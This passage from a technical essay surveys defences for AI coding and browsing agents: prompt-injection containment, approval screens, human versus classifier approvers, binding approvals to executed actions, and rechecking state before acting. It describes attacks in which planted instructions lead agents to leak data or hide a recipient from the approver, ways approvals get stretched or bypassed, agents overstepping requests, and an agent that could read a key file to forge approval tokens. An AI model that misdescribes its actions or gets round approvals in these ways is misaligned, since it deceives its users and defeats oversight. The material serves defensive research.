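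Some researchers accept the limit. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses work by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who present patterns that constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" and consider the trade-off worthwhile. They are surely right about the refund agent, because its possible actions are few and known, and a plan with branches can cover them. Debugging rarely allows such a plan, so two other designs let the agent read first and check its calls afterwards.

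AgentArmor lets the agent read and plan freely, then examines how the agent arrived at each call. It uses the agent's running record to build a graph of what the agent did, which earlier text influenced each decision and which values went into each call, and it checks this graph against security rules. On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks to 3% and lowered usefulness by about 1%. That is a far smaller loss than SPA's, although the two tests are not directly comparable. However, AgentArmor has to infer which text influenced a decision, whereas CaMeL's interpreter can track where a value came from because it moves the value itself. If AgentArmor misses a link, it may allow a call that a hostile document prompted.

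A more promising approach for coding agents is to let untrusted text supply only some parts of a tool call. These agents must read issues, project documentation and test logs that outsiders can write to. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that applies a separate rule to each field of a call. A test log may supply the path of the file to edit, once trusted code has confirmed that the path is valid and inside the repository. CXI doesn't let the log choose the tool, mark a change as approved or cause a second attempt. Text that the agent only quotes, such as in a comment, needs no such permission, but CXI treats it as untrusted again if another agent later acts on it.

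CXI also requires one authorisation for making the call and another for the patch's effect. This matters because a patch based on a ticket is always influenced by untrusted content, and rules about individual fields can't determine whether the patch is good.

In 400 test episodes on code repositories, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. The other 169 failed for different reasons:

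- In 73, the harness couldn't parse the model's output.
- In 61, nothing authorised the effect of the proposed change.
- In 35, an authorised change ran but didn't do what the task required.

The security check clearly had a downside in only 61 episodes, about 15% of the total. In a separate test with adversarial choices, models proposed an unauthorised value for a field in 196 of 300 cases, so the check was needed. In another set of 192 cases, checking only that calls had the correct format let every unauthorised value through.

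Someone has to write all these rules. The policies for 24 kinds of operation covered 149 fields, and a first audit found 18 faults, including missing rules for data that can change a system's behaviour. A company would do better to start with its few dangerous operations, such as deployments and payments, than to write rules for every tool at once.

### What this means for a coding agent's planning mode

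Claude Code's planning mode and OpenDev's Planner both read the repository before they write a plan, so neither provides control-flow integrity, even if the harness blocks all edits during planning.

The payment company can reduce the amount of hostile text that reaches the planner. A separate model with no tools can read the ticket and return only the charge reference, the time and the amount, each in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. A free-text summary could still carry an instruction from the ticket to the planner. The engineer reads the customer's description and types any useful detail into the request. The planner then works from the checked values, the engineer's request and the reviewed main branch.

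Some untrusted text will remain. Outside libraries come with their own documentation, and a test log can contain whatever a customer typed into a name field. The company can require a check like CXI's on the fields that matter most, such as the target of a deployment. For the choice of steps, the company still depends on the engineer to notice a line in the plan that the double charge doesn't explain. The engineer also can't rely entirely on the agent's account of its work. In one of *CapLite*'s test cases, the agent made no unauthorised change, but an instruction planted in a review still affected the answer it gave its user.

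## Showing the approver what will happen

The engineer can notice an unexplained line in a plan only if they are paying attention and the plan accurately describes what the agent will do. A builder affects both by choosing how much one approval covers, whether a person or a model gives it, and what the approver sees beforehand.

### One action, a whole plan or a standing rule

The narrowest approval covers a single tool call. The user sees the actual command, but a long task may require dozens of approvals. Approving a plan takes one decision for the whole task, but the plan describes later calls only in general terms. A standing rule saves the most time because the harness runs matching calls without an approval prompt, including calls the user would not have expected.

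People seem to give plans more thought than permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission requests. This doesn't show that they would notice a step planted by an attacker, since some users probably reject a plan because they want a different fix.

People tend to write broad standing rules. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active terminal users had written a rule that allows some shell commands by June 2026. Some of these rules allow every command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive.

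A harness can offer narrower rules. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry and approves a search of the sales folder. The harness applies that approval to later work in the same folder, but prompts the user again before the agent opens a file of credentials. It blocks the agent from emailing a private key to an outsider.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose standing rules that fix the recipient, cap the amount and the number of uses, and expire. They simulated an attacker who tries to stretch an approval to a new recipient. Offering these rules cut the attacker's success from 20% to zero when the approver checked the main details of each request. It raised success from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval of a rule also covers its later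 uses. The simulated approvers' behavior is based on assumptions about human attention, but the danger of a carelessly approved rule seems real.

For the payment-service agent, the engineer could approve the plan once, set a standing rule allowing the exact test command, and approve each deployment separately.

### How well people and classifiers judge

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Many of these approvals may be justified, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. To find out what people do when a command is harmful, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation,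 but not which behavior it measured.

Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, which implies that requiring both to approve would have stopped just those 6 more than the classifier alone and still let 110 through. Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

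Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The study tested whether people notice one obviously dangerous command among routine prompts while working in code that isn't theirs and that the command couldn't damage. An engineer about to deploy to a live payment service would probably take more care. The danger was also visible in the command's text, which favors a classifier that reads every word. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the people or the classifier refused.

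Anthropic's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. It covered sessions the company's safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

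The classifier does less well when the agent oversteps while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic now says a user who wants to lift such a block must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. The approval then normally covers only that one action.

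*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people have to stay involved because no model can supply information that the user never gave. The paper found that 15 of 21 production agents asked users to approve actions while running. The classifier's misses support the paper's argument, but a person who has the missing information can't help if they approve without reading. It seems better to let the classifier handle routine commands and have the engineer review the few actions, such as a deployment, that depend on what only the engineer knows. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

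Neither kind of approver limits what an action can do once it is approved. If a classifier wrongly approves an action, that action runs with whatever access the agent has. In Anthropic's study, about one dangerous command in nine would have run. Sandboxing the agent or withholding a credential, such as the payment company's deployment key, limits the damage even when the approver makes a mistake.

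### When an ordinary last step completes something forbidden

Some requests look harmless unless the approver knows what the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The task then goes wrong:

1. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a planted instruction.
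2. It follows the instruction and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`.
3. It asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse, but approving it sends the auditor data the user wanted to keep private.

To detect such cases, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. Let L(z) be the recorded sources of z. When the agent writes a file z′ from inputs z₁, …, zₖ, the monitor makes sure that

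L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The raw rows therefore stay among the sources of `report.csv`, whatever the agent calls the file. A legitimate file of totals would also come from the raw rows, so the monitor must also consider what the agent did with those rows. If the monitor's records are incomplete, it returns "unknown" rather than treating the action as safe.

The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It then states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind that statement, but the screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction.

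Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
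| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contain the same facts, and the difference between them is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence view, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The extra information also made decisions take twice as long as with a short description, so a builder should probably reserve it for actions with serious consequences.

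Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. This is probably because they only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers came across one dangerous command in the middle of other work. Anthropic's setup is closer to everyday use, so people would probably do worse with all four interfaces in a real job.

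The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with a small language model as the agent, this cut the number of attack runs with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor also blocked the unknown cases in these tests, but Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those to a person with a note of what is missing.

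### A description the agent doesn't write

The consequence view takes its facts from the monitor. If the agent writes the description instead, an agent that has followed a planted instruction can leave out what the approver needs to know. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they read a card that separate, trusted software had produced from the actual tool call.

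Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the description. In most of those refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had put in the test messages. Without those cases, the refusal rate would have been about 2%.

These results apply to automated approvers, because no people took part. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time both without the card and with a card that included the agent's explanation, but only 5% of the time when the card left the explanation out. The card also needs to be complete. With a different simulated approver, 20% of attacks succeeded when the screen showed only the payee and the amount, compared with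 6% for the full card, because the shorter screen left out details such as extra recipients.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the property that such a card should have consent integrity. For an action A, let R(A) be the description that the approver sees. Weng sets four conditions:

- Trusted software produces R(A) from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
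- R(A) includes every security-relevant fact, such as network destinations, access to credentials, irreversible deletions and writes outside the project.
- The agent cannot alter the approval screen or answer it.
- Approval binding holds, so only A can run under the approval.

No software can always determine what a program will do, so none can meet the second condition for every command. Weng therefore defines a version that depends on the analyser, the program that examines the action. R(A) must include every security-relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify the action, R(A) must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent silent bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the approver saw neither the relevant fact nor a warning.

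Suppose the payment-service agent asks to run a deployment script and describes it as "release the retry fix". Under Weng's definition, the engineer might instead see that the script connects to the production server, uses the deployment key and starts a compiled program that the analyser can't inspect. The engineer still wouldn't know whether that program is safe, but could ask a colleague about it before approving.

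Weng's prototype shows how hard this is to do well. On 1,330 examples of ordinary Unix tools put to harmful use, it silently passed 10.0%. It identified a specific danger in 405 of the others and marked the remaining 792 as uninspectable. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on its trusted list. An engineer who saw that warning so often would soon ignore it. Adding tools to the list reduces the warnings, but every silent pass involved a tool already on it. The prototype also covers only part of the definition, because Weng assumes but doesn't implement the protected screen and the software that would intercept every action.

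### Running the command before deciding

Another way to describe a command accurately is to run it where its effects can be undone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records changed files, attempted connections and reads of credentials. A separate model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

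Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two versions apart.

| What the approver had to go on | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
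|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with a substitute classifier model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The second row used an OpenAI model as a substitute classifier, so that result tests auto mode's design, not Anthropic's shipped product. The same model was the approver in the last three rows. When it wasn't shown observed effects, it could prevent much of the harm only by also refusing most of the safe twins. Showing it observed effects instead of predicted ones left slightly more harm (8 tasks rather than 4) but almost eliminated the false refusals.

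At the payment company, this would work well for a test script that might write to the wrong place, but not for the deployment, which Caper couldn't undo. A program could also detect the container and do nothing harmful until it runs elsewhere. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper.

### Who answers for a deceptive project

In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, showed that the approval dialogs in some AI coding assistants named a different file from the one the assistant would write to. Wiz had reported such problems to six vendors. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated them as vulnerabilities and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes when Wiz published. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

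Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, arguing that the decision was the user's because they had agreed twice, first by trusting the folder when the session began and then by approving the edit. Wiz replied that a person can't give informed consent to an edit if the dialog names the wrong file. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes the wider question as whether a tool should protect users from a deceptive project or leave them to judge the project themselves.

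Wiz has the better argument about the dialog. If trusting a folder meant agreeing to every later edit, there would be no reason for the harness to prompt for approval of edits. The harness can check a file's actual location before it prompts, but the user sees only the displayed name. Anthropic is right, though, that a tool can't protect people from everything in a project they choose to trust. If an engineer runs a stranger's test suite, the stranger's code runs even if the dialog was accurate. It seems fair to hold the vendor responsible for what the dialog displays and the user responsible for deciding which projects to trust.

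Claude Code now warns users in these cases. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning first appeared in version 2.1.32, on 5 February 2026, nine days before Anthropic received the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Wiz confirms that versions 2.1.173 and later display the warning.

Wiz advises vendors to work out a file's real location before asking for approval, to warn the user if it is outside the project, and to write nothing until the user agrees. Windsurf instead changed the file before showing its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, so rejecting the edit could only undo it. The Hacker News recommends that users limit the agent's file access or run it in a sandbox or container, and that they not use Augment or Windsurf on untrusted projects until those vendors release fixes.

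## Binding an approval to the action that runs

An accurate approval screen protects the engineer only if the harness runs the action shown on it. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) found that some released products let a pending action change after a person had approved it, while another rejected the change. Even an unchanged action can have effects that the approver did not expect.

### What has to match

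Under approval binding, an approval authorises a call only if the complete operation, when it runs, matches what the person approved. The complete operation includes the tool, every argument and the target, after the harness has filled in defaults and expanded any shorthand. The approval is also valid only for the same person, agent, session and period.

Kumar recommends these checks immediately before an action runs:

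1. Refuse if the approval is missing, expired, revoked or already used, or if it belongs to another person or task.
2. Rebuild the complete operation and compare it with the approved one. If they differ in any way that matters, refuse or ask again.
3. Check the operation against the policy now in force.
4. Mark the approval as used in the same step that releases the action, so that it can't authorise a second one.
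5. Log the approved operation, the actual operation, the decision and the effect.

The approval should release the stored call and do nothing else. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) adds that the approval must not rewrite the call or reverse a refusal by the data's owner.

The formal definition by Wang given earlier depends on what counts as falling outside a grant. A grant G records the person, agent, session, tool and scope. The scope is either one exact command or a pattern, such as any command that starts with `npm run test`. A later call c has its own agent, session, tool and arguments. D_G(c) is true if c fits the scope and comes from the same agent and session as the grant. For an exact command, every character has to match. Binding fails if the harness runs c without asking again and

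¬D_G(c) or E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c).

If a support worker approves a €40 refund, a €400 refund meets the left-hand condition because it falls outside the grant. The earlier commit whose hook adds another file meets the right-hand condition because its effects exceed the grant.

### Six kinds of binding failure

Wang sorts these failures into six classes. Five each correspond to a detail that the approval should have kept fixed, such as the session or the arguments. The sixth, semantic failure, involves misleading descriptions like those discussed in the previous section. The table gives a harmless example of each class and how often it occurred in Wang's experiment. Tool failure has two rows because Wang tested two versions.

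| Failure | Harmless example | Runs in which it occurred (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A rule allows test commands, and the test script also reads a file that the rule doesn't mention | 20 of 20 (84–100%) |
| Argument | A rule allows one exact commit command, and a hook adds another file to the commit | 9 of 20 (26–66%) |
| Temporal | A rule from an earlier session lets the agent read a file in a new session | 20 of 20 (84–100%) |
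| Tool (different tool) | A rule allows the web tool to fetch pages from one site, and the agent tries to reach another address through the shell | 0 of 19 (0–17%) |
| Tool (same name) | A rule allows `cat`, which prints files, but the shell finds another program called `cat` that also writes to one | 20 of 20 (84–100%) |
| Delegation | The main agent may run a script that adds a line to a status file, and a subagent runs it instead | 18 of 19 (75–99%) |
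| Semantic | The agent's description of a command doesn't name the file that the command touches | 2 of 20 (3–30%) |

Wang ran one harness, Claude Code 2.1.197, with one model and 19 or 20 valid runs per scenario. There was no attacker, and every task was benign. Nobody approved anything during the runs, because rules in the settings file stood in for a person's earlier approvals.

In the commit scenario, the rule allowed only the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, and the hook added the user's scratch notes to the commit in 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a wide 95% interval of 26% to 66%). In 10 other runs, the agent tried a command narrower than the approved one, typically naming only the source file, and Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the rule. The agent attempted no commit in the remaining run.

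The `cat` scenario also shows why a well-behaved model is not enough. In one run, the model decided against using its read permission to write, but by then the substitute program had already written to the file. A harness could prevent this by finding the program's full path before approval, recording its hash and running only that file.

Wang's rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary work. The runs were also not fully independent, because each new session loaded a summary of an earlier one.

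Some of the rates also depend on Wang's assumption that a grant covers only the session and agent present when the user gave it, unless the settings specify otherwise. Many people who choose a standing rule want it to last, and many would expect a subagent to work under the same rules as the main agent. The temporal and delegation results therefore mostly show that Claude Code's grants are broader than Wang's definition allows. Claude Code's behavior in the commit case is harder to defend this way, because neither the hook nor the extra file appears in the approved command.

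### A keyed token for each approval

Wang proposes a repair called the Approval Token. A mediator, which is a process separate from the model, creates a token for each approval and stores it. Before a tool call runs, the mediator computes the token that the call would need and looks for a match among the stored ones. It refuses the call if there is no match. The token is

HMAC-SHA256ₖ(principal, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry).

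SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes. HMAC-SHA256 also mixes in a secret key k, so only a program with the key can compute a valid token.

Suppose a support worker at the payment company approves a refund of €40 at 14:00, and the approval lasts 15 minutes. The token would cover these details:

| Field | Value at approval | A change that makes the token invalid |
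|---|---|---|
| Principal | The support worker | The agent is now acting for another employee |
| Agent | The main refund agent | A subagent makes the call |
| Session | This afternoon's session | The agent makes the call in a new session |
| Tool | `send_refund` | The agent uses a general payment tool |
| Arguments | Fingerprint of the account number and €40.00 | The amount or the account changes |
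| Scope | This exact call | The call no longer fits the approval |
| Expiry | 14:15 | The agent makes the call at 14:20 |

At 14:05 the agent sends the refund, but the amount is now €400.00. The account is unchanged, but the new amount gives the arguments a different SHA-256 fingerprint from the approved one. The mediator combines the new fingerprint with the other six fields in the formula and gets a token that it never issued, so it refuses the refund. It would also refuse €39.99, because it checks whether the arguments match the approved ones, not whether the change is harmful. The support worker has to approve the new amount before the refund can go out.

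This works only when the worker approves an exact call. Wang's prototype hashes the text of the rule for both exact approvals and standing rules. For an exact approval, it detects a changed amount by comparing the command character by character with the approved one. A standing rule for any refund contains no amount to record or compare, so a refund of €400 would match it as well as one of €40. A standing rule for payments therefore needs its own limits, such as the fixed recipient and capped amount that Kodathala and colleagues propose.

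The seven fields also don't record whether the agent has already used the approval. An identical second refund at 14:10 would match the same token unless the mediator had deleted it. For payments, a builder should add a unique random number to each approval and have the mediator accept it only once.

Wang's prototype never passes the agent the key used to compute tokens, but it stores the key in a file that the agent's user account can read. An agent that read the file could compute valid tokens for itself. Wang suggests keeping the key under a separate service account, in a secrets manager or in dedicated hardware, but has not tested any of these.

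### What the token fixed

Wang tested the token by replaying the tool calls from 118 recorded runs through the mediator and counting how many failures would still have happened. The replay covered every scenario in the table except the substitute `cat` program.

Delegation failures fell from 18 of 19 runs to none, because the subagent's identity didn't match the one in the token. Temporal failures fell from 20 of 20 to none. Wang then ran three live sessions of each kind, and the mediator blocked the call in all six.

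The temporal test shows only that the mediator refuses a call whose session doesn't match the stored token's. Claude Code's standing rules don't include the session they came from, so Wang gave the token an invented earlier session. Wang did not record a real approval being given in one session and reused in another.

None of the six live sessions finished its task after the refusal. In the delegation runs, Wang had instructed the main agent not to run the script itself, which ruled out the obvious alternative to delegating. In practice, a user could issue a new token to the subagent, but Wang didn't test whether the mediator can allow legitimate delegation while blocking the rest.

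The token did not reduce scope failures, which still occurred in all 20 runs. Argument failures fell only from 9 to 8. In the one run that changed, the agent had appended a harmless `git status` to the approved commit command. Claude Code had accepted the longer command, but the mediator required an exact match.

In the other eight runs, the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry all matched the approval. Only the effect differed, because the hook ran inside the command, where the mediator couldn't observe it. The scope scenario works the same way, with a test script instead of a hook. In one live session, the mediator blocked five of the agent's six shell commands and allowed only the exact commit command, but the scratch notes were still committed.

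Checking whether the environment had changed since the approval would not have helped either, because the hook was there from the start. Wang concludes that the harness would have to work out a command's effects before anyone approves it, and leaves that as an open problem.

### Signing a description of the call

Kodathala and colleagues call their own approach effect binding, which suggests that it might solve this problem. They take the idea from European payment rules, under which the code that confirms a payment must be tied to its amount and payee. Their system applies this to every argument of a tool call:

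1. The agent sends the call to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form. This description, Δ, contains the tool, the arguments, all the targets, the user, the agent, the session and the expiry time. The gateway stores Δ and computes its fingerprint h = SHA-256(Δ).
3. The user reads a card made from Δ on their phone, and the phone signs a message that contains h and a number used only once.
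4. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

If the agent resubmits the call with different arguments, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. This design is stronger than Wang's token because each approval works only once and the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call.

In simulated trials, Kodathala and colleagues tried four kinds of misuse after approval: changing the arguments, replaying a used approval, extending a grant to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the run or session. With effect binding, none succeeded when the simulated approver checked the main details.

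The phone made no measurable difference in the trials. A trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and standing grants caused the three differences. A separate device should help when an attacker controls that screen, but the trials didn't test this. The phone's signature also lets an outsider verify later who approved the call. A company that needs neither benefit can start with the confirmation screen.

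Many agent frameworks lack even basic binding. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved call fixed, and one did so unless someone could write to its session store. In the other four, a later step or another party could change what ran. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), LangChain's approval component matches approvals to calls by their position in a list, while OpenAI's Agents SDK uses the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. If a framework doesn't bind arguments, a builder can store the approved call in a trusted service and allow only that service to resume the run.

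But effect binding doesn't solve Wang's problem. Suppose the developer approves `git commit -m "wip"` through the gateway. Δ contains that command, the developer's phone signs its fingerprint, and the gateway runs exactly the stored command. The hook then adds the scratch notes, but the gateway detects no mismatch because Δ hasn't changed. Kodathala and colleagues use "effect" to mean a full description of the request, not what the action changes in the world, which is where the hook's addition belongs.

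The difference matters less for a refund than for a shell command, because a refund's account and amount describe most of what will happen, while a request to run a shell command may show very little about what the command will do.

### When identical calls have different effects

The same gap appears in released software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examined 17 fixed vulnerabilities in which a lasting effect fell outside the scope of an approval. Twelve of them required no change between the approval and the action, so a check for such changes would have missed them.

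*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) proves that no rule can close the gap between the approved action and the one that runs if it sees only the recorded call. Consider the same commit command in two repositories. The rule should run the command in the first, which has no hook, and ask again in the second, where a hook adds a file. If the recorded calls are identical, the rule has the same probability p of running the command and the same probability r of asking again in both repositories. Always deciding correctly would require both p and r to equal 1, which is impossible because p + r ≤ 1. The rule must therefore sometimes be wrong in at least one repository, however strong its cryptography.

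The harness therefore needs more information. Zhang and colleagues built a program that reads a project's install scripts, build files and hooks before the approval. It predicts which of six kinds of effect a command will have: starting processes, changing files, changing the environment, using the network, using containers or calling outside tool servers. The prediction then becomes part of the approval record.

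They tested it on 17 workflows from projects not used to develop the program. Records based on the command alone missed 10 effects, while records that included the predictions missed 3. However, the accompanying policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including 9 where the run had no effects beyond those the command alone implied.

The six kinds are also too broad for the commit example, because a commit changes files whether or not it includes the scratch notes. The program would probably detect the hook and ask the developer, but its record wouldn't name the extra file.

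An alternative is to run the action where its effects can be undone, then approve the result. Caper, the system by Wu and colleagues described earlier, does this for shell commands. In their example, `make clean && make` deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines `clean` differently. Caper's report shows the approver which of these happened. On 682 tasks in a public benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with the other systems tested.

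*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to business software. In its example, a database update succeeds but also leaves behind a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, collects changes before they become permanent, compares them with what the application approved, and makes them permanent only if they match. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every incorrect change that the researchers tested. It can stop only changes inside the boundary it controls, so it couldn't recall an email that had already been sent.

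A builder can easily do the same for commits. A commit stays on the developer's machine until someone pushes it, so the harness can create it, list its files and undo it if the developer didn't approve one of them.

### Binding a deployment to its files

The payment company can't undo a deployment so easily, so it has to specify in advance what it is approving. Approving the deployment script is not enough, because the script usually loads other files that determine what it does. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a script that runs Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. The script can stay the same while a colleague edits a Terraform file to give the new service permission to write to a storage area.

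Hossen defines A(R, t) as the set of files in repository R that task t is configured to read. An approval is sound if it covers every file in this set, and exact if it covers no others. The harness computes a fingerprint of each file, combines the fingerprints into one, and repeats the calculation before the task runs. If any covered file has changed, the results differ and the harness asks for a new approval. If the tool loads a whole folder, the approval must cover the folder so that adding a file also counts as a change.

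An approval tied only to the main file would often miss changes to other files the task reads. Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, each with one main file that a person might approve. Of the 542 commits that changed any file the task would read, 296 (55%) left the main file untouched. One repository accounts for 130 of those 296, and without it the share is 44%. A standing approval tied to all the files the task reads would have needed renewing on about one commit in ten.

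The hard part is listing the files. Hossen asked two coding agents to list them, and 59 of their 62 records covered every file they should have. But in 16 attempts at one Terraform deployment, the agents produced five different sets of files, and two of the records included no Terraform files at all. The fingerprints in those two records were correct, so a harness that checked only the fingerprint would have accepted them. The list should come from the deployment tool's record of its inputs or from a file that the team reviews. The agent can suggest a list, but the harness shouldn't rely on it.

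For a single deployment, a simpler solution is to have the engineer approve one commit, which determines the contents of every file in the repository. The company's deployment service accepts only that commit, once, within an hour. The release therefore excludes anything a colleague merges later. The approval doesn't cover anything outside the repository, such as downloaded packages or the state of the production database.

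A standing rule can't be tied to a single commit, because it has to work as the code changes. For the test command, the company could tie the rule to the test script and its configuration, so that the engineer has to approve the command again if the agent rewrites either one. If the rule also covered every test file, the engineer would get a prompt almost every time the agent did its job. It makes more sense to let those files change and run the tests in a sandbox that has no deployment key or access to the billing database.

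## Checking that nothing relevant has changed before acting

Tying an approval to one commit keeps the code from changing after approval, but the live service can still change in ways that make deploying that commit a mistake. Suppose the engineer approves the retry fix at 10:00, and at 10:40 a colleague installs an emergency repair for an unrelated fault on the payment service. When the agent deploys at 11:00, it replaces the repaired version with a commit that lacks the repair. Approval binding worked, since the agent deployed exactly what the engineer approved, but the engineer's decision relied on the version that was live at 10:00.

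A builder can have the harness recheck the facts a plan relies on just before the agent acts, which shortens the gap between checking and acting. Some systems also offer an operation that checks and acts in a single step, which removes the gap.

### How thinking time widens the gap

An ordinary program can check a fact and act on it almost at once, but an agent has to send what it observed to a model and wait for a reply. Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning step of a browsing agent at 5 to 15 seconds. The web page keeps running in the meantime, and browsers have no standard way for an outside program to pause it.

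Under the definition given earlier, this delay causes a flaw if the page changes so that the same action a refers to a different target. In the Forbes example, a is "click this point". When the agent observes the page, Bind(a, s_c) is a link to an article, but by the time it clicks, Bind(a, s_u) is an advertisement that has loaded over the link. If the advertisement had loaded in the margin, the page would have changed but the click would still have opened the article.

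### Ten browsing agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on DynWeb, a benchmark of nine synthetic pages that change on a fixed schedule, and on five real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets. They sorted the changes into three kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | A subscription box appears over the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
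| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for at most $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Three agents passed all five interface-change cases. They select a page element, such as a particular link, instead of a point on the screen. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if the element disappears, the click usually fails. This doesn't help when a price changes, because the agent still clicks the intended "Buy" button.

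Some of the failures are mild. In two of the real-website cases, the agent fails if it reports a share or Bitcoin price that has since moved, which could happen to a person too. The expiry cases mostly stop the agent from finishing its task. The results are good evidence that these agents don't recheck the page before acting, but they don't show how often ordinary websites cause harm this way.

### Validating the page just before the click

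Jiang and colleagues also built a check that runs alongside the agent:

1. When the agent observes the page, the check starts recording changes to its elements, text and layout.
2. It keeps recording while the model chooses an action.
3. Just before the click, it looks at the record. If the record is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the check cancels the click and alerts the user.

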